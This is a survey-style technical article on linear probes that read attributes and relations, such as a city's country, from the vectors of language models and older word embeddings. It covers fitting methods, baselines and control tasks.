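# Linear probes for attributes and relations in learned embeddings

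## Entities, attributes and the vectors that represent them

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It turns each piece of the text into a vector, a list of numbers shaped by training, which researchers call an embedding or a representation. A linear probe is a simple test of what information a vector holds. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the products, and the total is used to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the city the vector represents is in France. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks. Probes for facts about people, places and companies are of particular interest because language models correctly complete many sentences about them, although nobody programmed the facts in. The facts are stored somewhere in the model's numbers,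 but researchers still disagree about in what form.

### Triples and three tasks

*Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) gives the example sentence "Paris is located in the country of France", which has a subject (Paris), a relation (located in country) and an object (France). These form the triple (Paris, located in country, France). *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) cites uses of this format from 1956 onwards. Fixing the relation and object of a triple while leaving the subject open gives an attribute. Here the attribute is "located in country: France", which is true of Paris and Lyon and false of Berlin.

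Attribute classification and object prediction are different tasks, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. In attribute classification, a probe takes the vector for Paris and decides whether the attribute "located in country: France" holds. In object prediction, the method is given the relation and has to produce France, possibly from the model's entire vocabulary. The tasks are similar when the list of countries is short, since one can run a probe for each country and choose the one with the highest score. They differ more for relations that pair each subject with its own object. Only one city has the attribute "capital of: France", so a probe trained on that city cannot be tested on another, and Chanin and colleagues drop such relations from their evaluation. Object prediction still makes sense for these relations, because a method can learn the relation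 from some countries and be tested on others.

Relation classification is the task of identifying which relation a text expresses between two entities, such as Paris and France. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) gave probes five candidate relations and five labelled examples of each. The best probes, which chose correctly in about 90% of cases, took their input from attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another, at the point just before the second entity appears. When Popovič and Färber kept only what the heads had carried over from the first entity, accuracy fell to about 65%. The vector for Paris may be useful for predicting France, but it is much less useful for identifying which relation a sentence expresses.

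### One vector per token and layer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words: Berlin, in Chanin and colleagues' example, becomes "Ber" and "lin". Each token starts with a vector from a lookup table, and the vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

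$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state, the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which draws on the vectors of this token and all earlier ones. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. The outcome is a grid of vectors. Llama 3.1 8B, a model that recent studies often use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so if each word of "Paris is located in the country of" is one token, those seven words produce 224 hidden states.

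A researcher who wants "the vector for Paris" has to pick one cell of this grid. The usual choice is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, at a stated layer, and this is called the subject vector. Researchers use the last token because information in these models flows only from left to right. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of the Space Needle, the tower in Seattle. At "Space", the text could still continue with "Space Station" or "Space Jam", so a model can hardly add facts about Seattle before it has processed "Needle".

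*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the vector at a name's last token does not in general hold the whole name. "Mandelbrot", which takes four tokens, is much harder to recover from the vector at its final "t" than "France" is from the vector at its only token. The experiment tested only names, so the vector may still hold the entity's attributes, but the result is a reason for caution when using it to represent entities with long names.

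A subject vector also depends on the words before it. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that, in four models, a year in the prompt shifts the subject vector towards the facts of that year. Later words cannot affect the vector, so "Paris" at the start of a text has the same vector whether "Texas" or "France" follows. To get around this, *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) feeds each sentence to the model twice and takes the vector from the second mention.

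### From the last hidden state to a word

After the final layer the model has to turn a vector into a prediction. It does so with the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In the notation of Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, the probability that token $y$ follows text $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}$$

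Here $f(x)$ is the final hidden state at the last token of the text ("of", in the Paris sentence) and $g(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$. The product $f(x)^\top g(y)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $f(x)$, so every transformer ends in a large set of linear readouts, one for each token $y$. The readout for "France" applies to the vector at "of" and scores "France" as the next token. A probe for "located in country: France" instead applies to the vector at "Paris", before the relation appears in the text, and often many layers earlier.

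The object needs a vector as well. Hernandez and colleagues use the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object's first token. This is convenient but loses the distinction between objects that begin with the same token, such as "Bill Gates" and "Bill of Rights". Chanin and colleagues instead average the hidden states of all the object's tokens at an earlier layer. Both count as object vectors, so results depend on which layer and definition a paper uses.

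### How attributes get into the subject vector

The idea that facts about Paris sit in the vector at "Paris" rests on experiments from 2022 and 2023. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stored all the hidden states. They then added random noise to the subject's starting vectors, which usually makes the model get the answer wrong, and repeated the noisy run with a single clean hidden state restored. The more this raises the probability of the right answer, the more that state matters. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from MLPs. Restoring an MLP's output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

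Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information onwards and arrived at an account in three steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the subject vector with many attributes.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers draws the requested attribute out of the subject vector.

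To study the enrichment step, they applied the unembedding to the subject vector at each layer and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

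In the extraction step, the output of attention at GPT-2's last token had the answer as its top-scoring word in at least one layer for 68.2% of the queries. In the subject vector, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average among some 50,000 tokens. So the unembedding alone is a poor way to find France in the vector for Paris. The vector also holds much other information, so a useful readout has to be specific to the attribute or the relation.

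Later work has supported the general outline but revised much of the detail. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) swapped hidden states between prompts in four newer models. Replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" changed the answer from Paris to Tokyo, and such swaps succeeded in 90–100% of cases in early and middle layers. The same swap at the last token of the prompt almost never worked until the late layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that early MLPs played the dominant role in GPT and Llama models, but early attention contributed more in Qwen models.

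The steps are also less orderly than the account suggests. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reports that retrieving a single fact typically requires several non-adjacent layers, and that for most facts a different set of layers would also work. For extraction, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that pull out attributes whether or not the prompt is about them, so that only the sum of many contributions gives the right answer. Even so, by the middle layers the subject vector usually carries attributes that a method could try to read, which is what matters for probing.

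### The linear probe

For a subject vector $s$, a linear probe computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot s + c$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights, one for each coordinate of $s$, and $c$ is a constant that some methods leave out. A score above zero means that the probe assigns the attribute to the subject.

Suppose that hidden states had only two coordinates, with Paris at (2, 3), Berlin at (4, 1) and Tokyo at (−1, 2). Take a probe for "located in country: France" with weights (1, 2) and constant −7. Paris scores 1×2 + 2×3 − 7 = 1, Berlin scores −1 and Tokyo −4, so the probe picks out Paris alone. Without the constant the scores are 8, 6 and 3, and all three cities would pass as French. A probe with no constant can still work if it competes with probes for other countries, which is how Chanin and colleagues score theirs:

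| City | France, w = (1, 2) | Germany, w = (2, −1) | Japan, w = (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (2, 3) | 8 | 1 | −1 |
| Berlin (4, 1) | 6 | 7 | −7 |
| Tokyo (−1, 2) | 3 | −4 | 4 |

The highest score in each row belongs to the right country.

Other weights work just as well for France. A probe with weights (0, 1) and constant −2.5 ignores the first coordinate and still accepts Paris and rejects the other two cities. Three cities are too few to decide between the two probes, and the problem is far worse with real hidden states. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe with a constant can separate 4,097 points in general position under any labelling, including a random one. Researchers who fit probes to labelled data therefore need many examples, or controls.

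### Readable and used

Suppose that the later layers of this toy model depend only on the second coordinate. Moving Paris from (2, 3) to (−1, 3) lowers its score on the probe with weights (1, 2) from 1 to −2, so the probe no longer classifies Paris as French. The model's answer stays the same because the second coordinate is still 3. Although the probe was accurate on all three cities, it did not describe how the model determines that Paris is in France.

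Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method. The two are trained separately, and the probe's accuracy does not show whether the model's predictions depend on the property. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate two claims. An attribute is linearly readable if some $w$ and $c$ keep the error below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation if a specified change to the vector produces the corresponding change in the output. They also want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data. They show with a model of the board game Othello that how the feature is defined can by itself decide the result. Probes for black against white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%.

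Trained networks do not always use the information that probes can read from them. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers that process nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, a distance, and which open bracket was on top of the stack from the hidden states. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, whereas blocking attention to the top bracket destroyed it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the model's task. An accurate probe for "located in country: France" is therefore not enough to establish how a model stores and uses that fact.

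Choosing between those pictures takes several kinds of evidence. Older embeddings, with one fixed vector per word or entity, show whether attributes become linearly readable without a transformer's layers. Probes fitted to labelled entities show which attributes are readable at which layer of a language model. Relation operators, which are matrices estimated from the model's derivatives, test whether one linear map can replace the model's computation from subject to object. Inverting such a matrix gives a classifier for each attribute, and comparing it with fitted probes shows which method needs less data and gives better answers. Only edits to the subject vector directly test whether the model uses the information that can be read from it. Applying one relation's operator to another relation tests how specific the operator is, and training data may explain why some relations are easier to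 read linearly than others. Theory can establish when linear structure must appear, and researchers can check a readout against known facts by training a model on facts they chose.

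## Evidence from embeddings with one fixed vector per word or entity

Before transformers, most systems that represented words or entities as vectors stored one fixed vector for each. The word "Paris" had the same vector in a sentence about France, Texas or Paris Hilton. This makes it simpler to test whether attributes and relations take a linear form, because there is no layer or context to choose. Some systems learned their vectors from triples, with a linear rule for relations built in. Others learned them from ordinary text without such a rule, so any linear pattern in those vectors is a finding about the text and the training method.

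### Matrices trained together with the vectors

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, trained a vector for every entity and a matrix for every relation at the same time, using only triples. To answer a query such as (Colin, aunt, ?), their system multiplies Colin's vector by the matrix for "aunt" and picks the entity whose vector is closest to the result.

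Training cannot simply minimise the distance between the result and the right answer, because setting everything to zero would make every distance zero. Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximised

$$G = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{K_c} \log \frac{e^{-\|R^c a^c - b^c\|^2}}{\sum_{v} e^{-\|R^c a^c - v\|^2}}$$

where $a^c$, $R^c$ and $b^c$ are the subject vector, relation matrix and object vector of triple $c$, and $v$ runs over all entities. The fraction approaches 1 when $R^c a^c$ is much closer to the right answer than to any other entity. $K_c$ is the number of correct answers to the query, so Colin's two aunts together count as much as the only answer to some other query.

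Paccanaro and Hinton's main test used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Twenty-four people and twelve relations gave 112 triples. With three coordinates per person, the system completed all 112, including 12 triples when they were left out of training. It did so even when the missing triples included both of Colin's aunts, so that the answer had to follow from everyone's other relationships. Hinton's 1986 neural network typically made one or two errors with only four triples missing.

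The vectors also encoded nationality, which no triple mentioned. In a version with two coordinates and six relations, the second coordinate was negative for every English person and positive for every Italian. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) and no constant therefore separates the two nationalities perfectly. However, two coordinates were too few for the rest of the data. Some married couples had identical vectors, and the system made 14 errors on the 112 triples.

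Picking the closest entity amounts to a contest between linear probes, which a little algebra makes clear. The squared distance from $Ra$ to a candidate object $b$ is $\|Ra\|^2 - 2\,b \cdot Ra + \|b\|^2$. The first term is the same for every candidate, so the closest object is the one with the highest value of

$$(2R^\top b) \cdot a - \|b\|^2$$

where $R^\top$ is $R$ with its rows and columns swapped. This is a weighted sum of the subject's coordinates plus a constant. Every attribute, such as "aunt: Jennifer", gets a linear probe this way without anyone fitting one.

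The drawback is that large matrices take many triples to learn. In a toy task with numbers instead of people and two coordinates per number, a new relation usually took six triples to learn when everything else stayed fixed. For a larger family tree, which needed more coordinates, Paccanaro and Hinton report that a new matrix took a very large number of triples. A matrix for the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B would have almost 17 million entries. Hernandez and colleagues later used the name LRE for a method that instead estimates such a matrix from a language model's derivatives.

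### Knowledge-graph embeddings

A knowledge graph is a large collection of triples, usually with many true ones missing. RESCAL (2011) and TransE (2013) are two well-known systems for predicting the missing triples. RESCAL has a matrix $R$ for each relation and scores a triple by $s^\top R\, o$, where $s$ and $o$ are the vectors of the subject and object. TransE has only a vector $r$ for each relation, and training moves $s + r$ close to $o$ for true triples.

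For a fixed relation and object, RESCAL's score is a linear probe of the subject with weights $Ro$. Researchers have since looked for the score's bilinear form inside trained transformers. TransE is more restrictive. If $s + r$ equalled $o$ exactly for both of Colin's aunts, the aunts would have to share a vector. When comparing different objects for the same subject, expanding the squared distance as before gives weights of $2o$ for every relation, so the probes for "born in: France" and "works in: France" differ only in their constants.

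In all these systems, the operator comes from the training objective. Correct answers on held-out triples show that the facts fit a linear form well enough to generalise, but not whether a system with another objective, such as predicting text, would arrive at the same form. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, a comparison of such systems, warns that a method can score well on the standard benchmarks by handling over-represented entities correctly while getting the others wrong.

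### Offsets between word vectors

Text-trained word vectors are better evidence on this point. The skip-gram method in word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, trains the vector of each word to predict the words that occur near it. Nothing in the objective refers to relations. Yet the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen". In general, if $a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to an unknown word, the offset method answers with

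$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \cos(x,\; a^* - a + b)$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction (1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular). With Tokyo, Japan and Paris as the three given words, the answer should be France. The operator is the same as in TransE, a single vector that one adds to the subject, but here nobody trained the vectors to obey it.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, offer an explanation. They model text as the product of a topic vector that drifts slowly through space, with words more likely to appear when their vectors point the same way as the topic. If the word vectors spread out evenly in all directions, the dot product of two of them approximates, on a logarithmic scale, how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict. Now take pairs such as king and queen or man and woman. The word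 "he" is more common near the first member of each pair, "dress" is more common near the second, and "walks" is about equally common near both. Suppose that for each such word $\chi$ the ratio of the two frequencies is about the same in every pair, and call it $\nu(\chi)$. Then

$$\frac{1}{d}\, v_\chi \cdot (v_a - v_b) \approx \log \nu(\chi)$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The right-hand side does not depend on the pair. A vocabulary supplies tens of thousands of these equations, and they have only a few hundred unknowns, the coordinates of $v_a - v_b$. Most of the noise averages out, and all pairs get roughly the same difference.

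Arora and colleagues tested whether each relation has its own direction, using vectors trained on Wikipedia and the relations in the Google analogy set, a standard collection of 14 categories. For each relation, they took the differences between paired vectors and computed the leading singular vector, which is the direction that best accounts for those differences. The average cosine between a difference and this direction was 0.51 (0.58 for semantic relations and 0.46 for grammatical ones). The average for the second singular vector was 0.035, and they conclude that each relation has one direction and that the rest resembles noise.

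That interpretation is generous. A vector whose cosine with the shared direction is 0.51 has only about a quarter of its squared length along that direction. The average for the second direction is near zero because positive and negative values cancel, as the standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.30 for individual relations show.

A shared direction may not reflect the relation at all. The differences between country and city vectors could share a direction simply because countries in general differ from cities in general. Shuffling the pairs, so that Paris goes with Japan and Tokyo with France, doesn't change the average of "country minus city", because the same countries and cities go into it. Measuring how much the correct pairing adds would require a comparison with shuffled pairs.

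### Nearest neighbours and word classes

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, asked how much of the offset method's accuracy comes from the offset. Standard practice is to exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the closest word to $a^* - a + b$ was $b$ in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%. The offset is usually too small to move the result far from $b$, so when the question words are excluded, the method often returns another word close to $b$.

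Linzen then tried a baseline that ignores the example pair and answers with the nearest neighbour of $b$. It got 70% of plurals right, because "bananas" is already close to "banana". Over the whole Google set, with one typical choice of vectors, the offset method scored 60%, this baseline scored 24%, and another baseline that uses $a^*$ and $b$ but not $a$ scored 31%. The offset method beat the baselines in every category, so the offsets carry some information, but much less than one would infer from the raw score.

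Reversing the questions exposed the same weakness. An offset from city to state should work equally well in reverse, but accuracy fell from 69% to 17% for US cities and from 90% to 53% for common capitals. Linzen points out that many cities are in the same state, so their offsets can hardly all be equal.

A low score can mislead in the other direction, since information may be present that a single offset fails to find. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, proposed a method called LRCos to recover more of it. For capitals, they fit a logistic regression (a linear probe whose score becomes a probability) that separates known capitals from countries and random words. To find the capital of France, they multiply each word's probability of being a capital by its cosine with "France" and take the highest product. They compared this with the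 ordinary offset and with an offset averaged over many pairs, on a set of 40 relations with 50 pairs each. The results for skip-gram vectors were:

| Type of relation | Offset from one pair | Average offset | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge (Athens, Greece) | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Word meaning (sofa, couch) | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Inflection (student, students) | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
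| Word formation (bake, baker) | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |

The ranking depends on the vectors. With GloVe, another popular method for training them, the average offset beat LRCos on world knowledge by 44.8% to 40.6%. On the occupations of famous people, with one set of vectors, the offset method was right 11% of the time and LRCos 52%. For Bach's occupation, the offset method tends to return another composer, because the vectors nearest to Bach's are those of composers, whereas the class probe in LRCos gives higher scores to words for occupations.

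LRCos is good evidence that word classes are linearly readable. It is weaker evidence about relations, because its training doesn't use the pairing. The regression is trained on a list of capitals that doesn't show which country each belongs to, and the method relies on cosine similarity to match countries with capitals. For "born in" and "died in", which both link people to places, the class probes would be nearly the same, and so would most of the answers.

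### Classifiers that learn only half of a pair

Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) found a related problem in classifiers that take two words and decide whether the first implies the second, as "cat" implies "animal" (*Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*). Such classifiers had scored well in earlier work, but on one of five datasets, a classifier given only the identity of the second word reached an F1 score of 0.96 (1 is perfect), and adding word vectors did not improve on it. If "animal" appears in many positive examples, a classifier can accept any pair that contains it, which Levy and colleagues call lexical memorization.

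Levy and colleagues then split the vocabulary so that no word occurred in both training and test pairs. This rules out memorizing particular words, but on four of the five datasets a classifier given only the second word's vector still came within five points of the best one. It had apparently learned to recognize typical category words. To check, they gave trained classifiers mismatched pairs such as (banana, animal). Across all datasets and settings, classifiers accepted mismatched pairs at about 0.94 times the rate at which they accepted correct pairs.

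For linear classifiers this could hardly have gone otherwise. A linear classifier on two word vectors computes

$$f(x, y) = u \cdot x + v \cdot y + c$$

and nothing in this sum depends on how $x$ and $y$ fit together. It follows that

$$f(\text{cat}, \text{animal}) + f(\text{banana}, \text{fruit}) = f(\text{cat}, \text{fruit}) + f(\text{banana}, \text{animal})$$

If both correct pairs score above zero, at least one of the wrong pairs must too. Taking the difference of the vectors instead of concatenating them does not help, since that only sets $u = -v$. To represent the pairing, a score must include products of coordinates of $x$ with coordinates of $y$, as in RESCAL. Levy and colleagues tried two classifiers that use the similarity of the two words. These accepted fewer mismatched pairs, but overall performance improved only slightly.

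They suspect that the vectors themselves lack the information. The phrase "animals such as cats" expresses the relation, but training on it only records that "such" occurs after "animals" and before "cats". The vectors store these as separate facts about "animals" and "cats", without recording that both came from the same phrase.

### Attributes of countries and cities

A probe for a single attribute avoids the pairing problem because its object is fixed. The probe for "located in country: France" has its own weights and does not need to work for Germany. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tested such probes on 260 countries and 1,645 cities. They used skip-gram vectors with 1,000 coordinates, trained on 100 billion words of news, and took facts from Freebase, a public database. For countries, these facts covered 247 yes-or-no attributes,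 such as membership of the World Bank, and 707 numeric attributes, such as population in a given year.

They fitted a separate logistic regression for each attribute on 60% of the countries and tested it on held-out countries. The split is essential because 1,000 weights are more than enough to fit about 156 training countries perfectly.

On unseen countries, the probes got 90% of the yes-or-no attributes right, against 86% for always giving the more common answer. The gain looks small because most attributes are false of most countries. The F-score, which gives no credit for correctly predicting that a country lacks an attribute, rose from 0.13 to 0.51. A model given the Freebase attributes themselves as input reached only 0.77, so the highest attainable score in this set-up was well below 1. For numeric attributes, Gupta and colleagues measured the distance between a country's predicted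 and true ranks among all countries. The average error was 22% of the length of the ranking, compared with 35% for always predicting the mean.

The probes predicted some attributes much better than others. They identified continents with 98% accuracy (84% for the baseline) and official languages with 89% (81% for the baseline), but did no better than the baseline on currencies. Location was the numeric attribute they predicted best. Gupta and colleagues used the predicted latitudes and longitudes to compute distances between cities, which correlated with the true distances at 0.88. The similarity of the raw vectors correlated with true distance only about half as strongly, so fitted weights were needed to separate the geographic information from the other information in the vectors.

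The errors show what the probes relied on. The probes placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near the Seychelles and Mauritius, and moved Central American countries towards South America. They predicted telephone calling codes well, although hardly any text discusses them, because codes beginning with 2 are African and codes beginning with 4 belong to western and northern Europe. Their predictions of numeric ISO codes, which follow alphabetical order, were worse than the baseline. The calling-code probe evidently predicts the code from the country's region. Testing on unseen countries does not guard against this, because codes correlate with region in those countries too.

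### From fixed vectors to vectors in context

These results set a baseline for probes on language models. If a probe can predict a country's continent from fixed vectors with 98% accuracy, a similar score on a transformer's hidden states is no evidence that its layers contributed anything, because the continent may already be readable from the transformer's input embeddings. To show that a later layer contributed, a researcher has to run the same probe on those embeddings and compare the scores. The difference should be larger for names that span several tokens.

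Probing word vectors cannot show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. A word2vec table does not complete sentences such as "Paris is located in the country of", so researchers cannot edit the vector for Paris and check whether the answer changes.

The form of operator that works on fixed word vectors may not work on a transformer's representations either. Offsets between word vectors work best for inflection, such as singular and plural. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested offsets in GPT-J, a transformer from 2021, by adding the average difference between subject and object vectors to new subject vectors. They found that this failed on inflectional relations.

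The causes of a relation's difficulty are more likely to be the same across models if they lie in the relation or the text. In *Distributed Prediction of Relations for Entities*, Gupta, Boleda and Padó report that the relations that were difficult for word vectors link one subject to many objects or lack recognisable wording in the text. Low frequency did not explain the difficulty. A transformer has an advantage with relations that lack recognisable wording. Gupta and colleagues noted that a sentence giving Spain's ISO code as 724 barely affects a vector that averages over all the contexts of "Spain". A language model is trained to predict "724" from all the preceding text, so it can learn the code from a few repetitions of that sentence. However, training does not require the model to store the code in a form that a linear probe could read from the vector for Spain.

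## Probes trained on labelled entities

Researchers usually test whether a language model stores a fact in readable form by fitting a probe to entities whose attributes they already know. For example, they train a probe for "located in country: France" on the subject vectors of some French cities and some others, then test whether it correctly classifies cities left out of training. Fitting the probe takes seconds. Most of the work is choosing the entities and ruling out other explanations for a good score.

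### The procedure

1. Collect entities and look up the attribute of each one, usually in a public database such as Wikidata.
2. Run every name through the model, alone or in a short prompt, and save the subject vector at each layer.
3. Divide the entities into a training set and a test set.
4. Fit the weights on the training set, and use only that set to choose the layer and other settings.
5. Score the probe on the test set.

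Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, followed this procedure for places and dates, and their datasets show problems that can arise before a probe is fitted. They kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, to exclude those the model had probably never learned about. About a quarter of the names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe on the last token of that name would mostly detect the word "Iowa", so they changed it to "Iowa's Dallas County". This helps only partly, because attention can still carry "Iowa" to the last token. They also kept all works by one creator on the same side of the split, so that a probe trained on one Queen song couldn't use it to infer the date of another in the test set.

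Choosing the layer by test score also leaks test data into the fit. A model with 32 layers gives 32 test scores, and the highest is partly luck. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, avoid this with nested cross-validation. They divide the labelled subjects into ten parts and hold out each in turn. They pick the layer by five-fold cross-validation on the other nine parts, then refit the probe on all nine and predict the tenth.

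### Fitting the weights

The simplest fit needs only two averages. If $\mu_1$ is the mean subject vector of the French cities in the training set and $\mu_0$ that of the other cities, the mean-difference probe uses

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot (\mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

so that a score of zero falls halfway between the two means. A handful of examples can be enough. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, build a time axis by subtracting the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones, and then rank the remaining texts along it. As a control they build further axes from texts picked without regard to date.

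The mean difference works best when the vectors in each class spread equally in every direction. Suppose that the two means differ by 2 in each of two coordinates, but that within each class the standard deviation is 3 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The first coordinate is much noisier, yet the mean difference gives both the same weight. With bell-shaped classes of equal size, it gets about 74% of cities right. The Fisher discriminant takes the noise into account:

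$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much the vectors of one class vary in each direction. The weights become proportional to (1, 9), and accuracy rises to about 85%. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other direction separates them better.

$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has no inverse if it is estimated from a few hundred cities. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore use $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. A very large $\lambda$ gives the direction of the mean difference. With few examples, a very small $\lambda$ gives a direction along which the training cities of each class do not vary, rather than the Fisher discriminant.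 This direction separates the training set perfectly but may be useless for any other city.

Logistic regression skips the covariance matrix and fits the weights to the labels directly. With $y_i = 1$ for French cities and $y_i = -1$ for the rest, it minimises

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot s_i + c)}\right) + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Logistic regression assumes that the log odds of being French change linearly along $w$, but makes no other assumption about how either class is distributed. If both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, the direction of $w$ approaches the Fisher direction as the number of examples grows.

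A linear support vector machine replaces the logarithm with $\max(0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot s_i + c))$. A city well on the correct side then contributes nothing to the sum, so the weights depend on the borderline cities and not on the spread of the others. This makes them sensitive to wrong labels and odd cases near the boundary. Logistic regression can also come to depend on borderline cases. When a hyperplane can separate the training examples, the direction of the logistic regression weights approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes as the penalty $\lambda$ shrinks.

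For numbers such as latitudes, the standard method is ridge regression. If the rows of $A$ are subject vectors and $Y$ holds the true values, the weights are

$$\hat{W} = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and it assumes that the number being predicted changes at a constant rate along some direction in the embedding space. Squaring gives large errors the most weight, so the fit depends more on separating Norway from Australia than on ordering the towns within Norway.

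The choice of method matters more when the classes overlap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with the mean difference for traits of a model's answers. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more. Mean differences also tend to be more stable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions separately on two halves of the same data. In English, with one model and the last token's vector, the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.86 for mean differences and only 0.52 for logistic regression, so the logistic regression direction depended heavily on which half was used.

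The directions also differ in meaning. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes a filter, the direction along which a concept is easiest to read, from a pattern, the direction in which the vectors move when the concept changes. If the direction for a city's size overlaps with the one for its country, a good filter for the country tilts away from size to cancel it out, whereas the mean difference, which is a pattern, does not. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a concept was not the best one for changing a model's output.

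### More weights than examples

A probe for France on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,097 free parameters, enough to fit almost any labelling of 100 cities. With 50 French cities and 50 others, 100% accuracy on the training set is therefore not evidence that the probe has learned anything about France. Many weight vectors reach that accuracy, and training with the penalty $\lambda$ selects one with small weights. This usually improves accuracy on new cities, but the penalty does not depend on which cities are French.

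Another remedy is to give the probe fewer coordinates. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and the probe uses only the positions along the top few. Mehri and Schütze use 16 such components for every relation and require at least 25 training subjects. Even these requirements exclude most of the available data. Only 13 of the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues collected had at least five different answers with enough subjects for each. The probe can also miss an attribute that accounts for little of the variation between subjects, because the attribute may lie outside the top 16 components.

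### Baselines and control tasks

Because most attributes are false of most entities, researchers report how much a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always giving the most common answer, or average the accuracy over classes so that rare answers count as much as common ones. Mehri and Schütze do both. Researchers can also shuffle the training labels and refit the probe. If it still beats chance on the test set, information is leaking between the training and test sets.

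Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test of how much a probe can memorise. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the probe on those tags instead. Grammar is no help here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They call the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity. On vectors from ELMo, an earlier language model, the results were:

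| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

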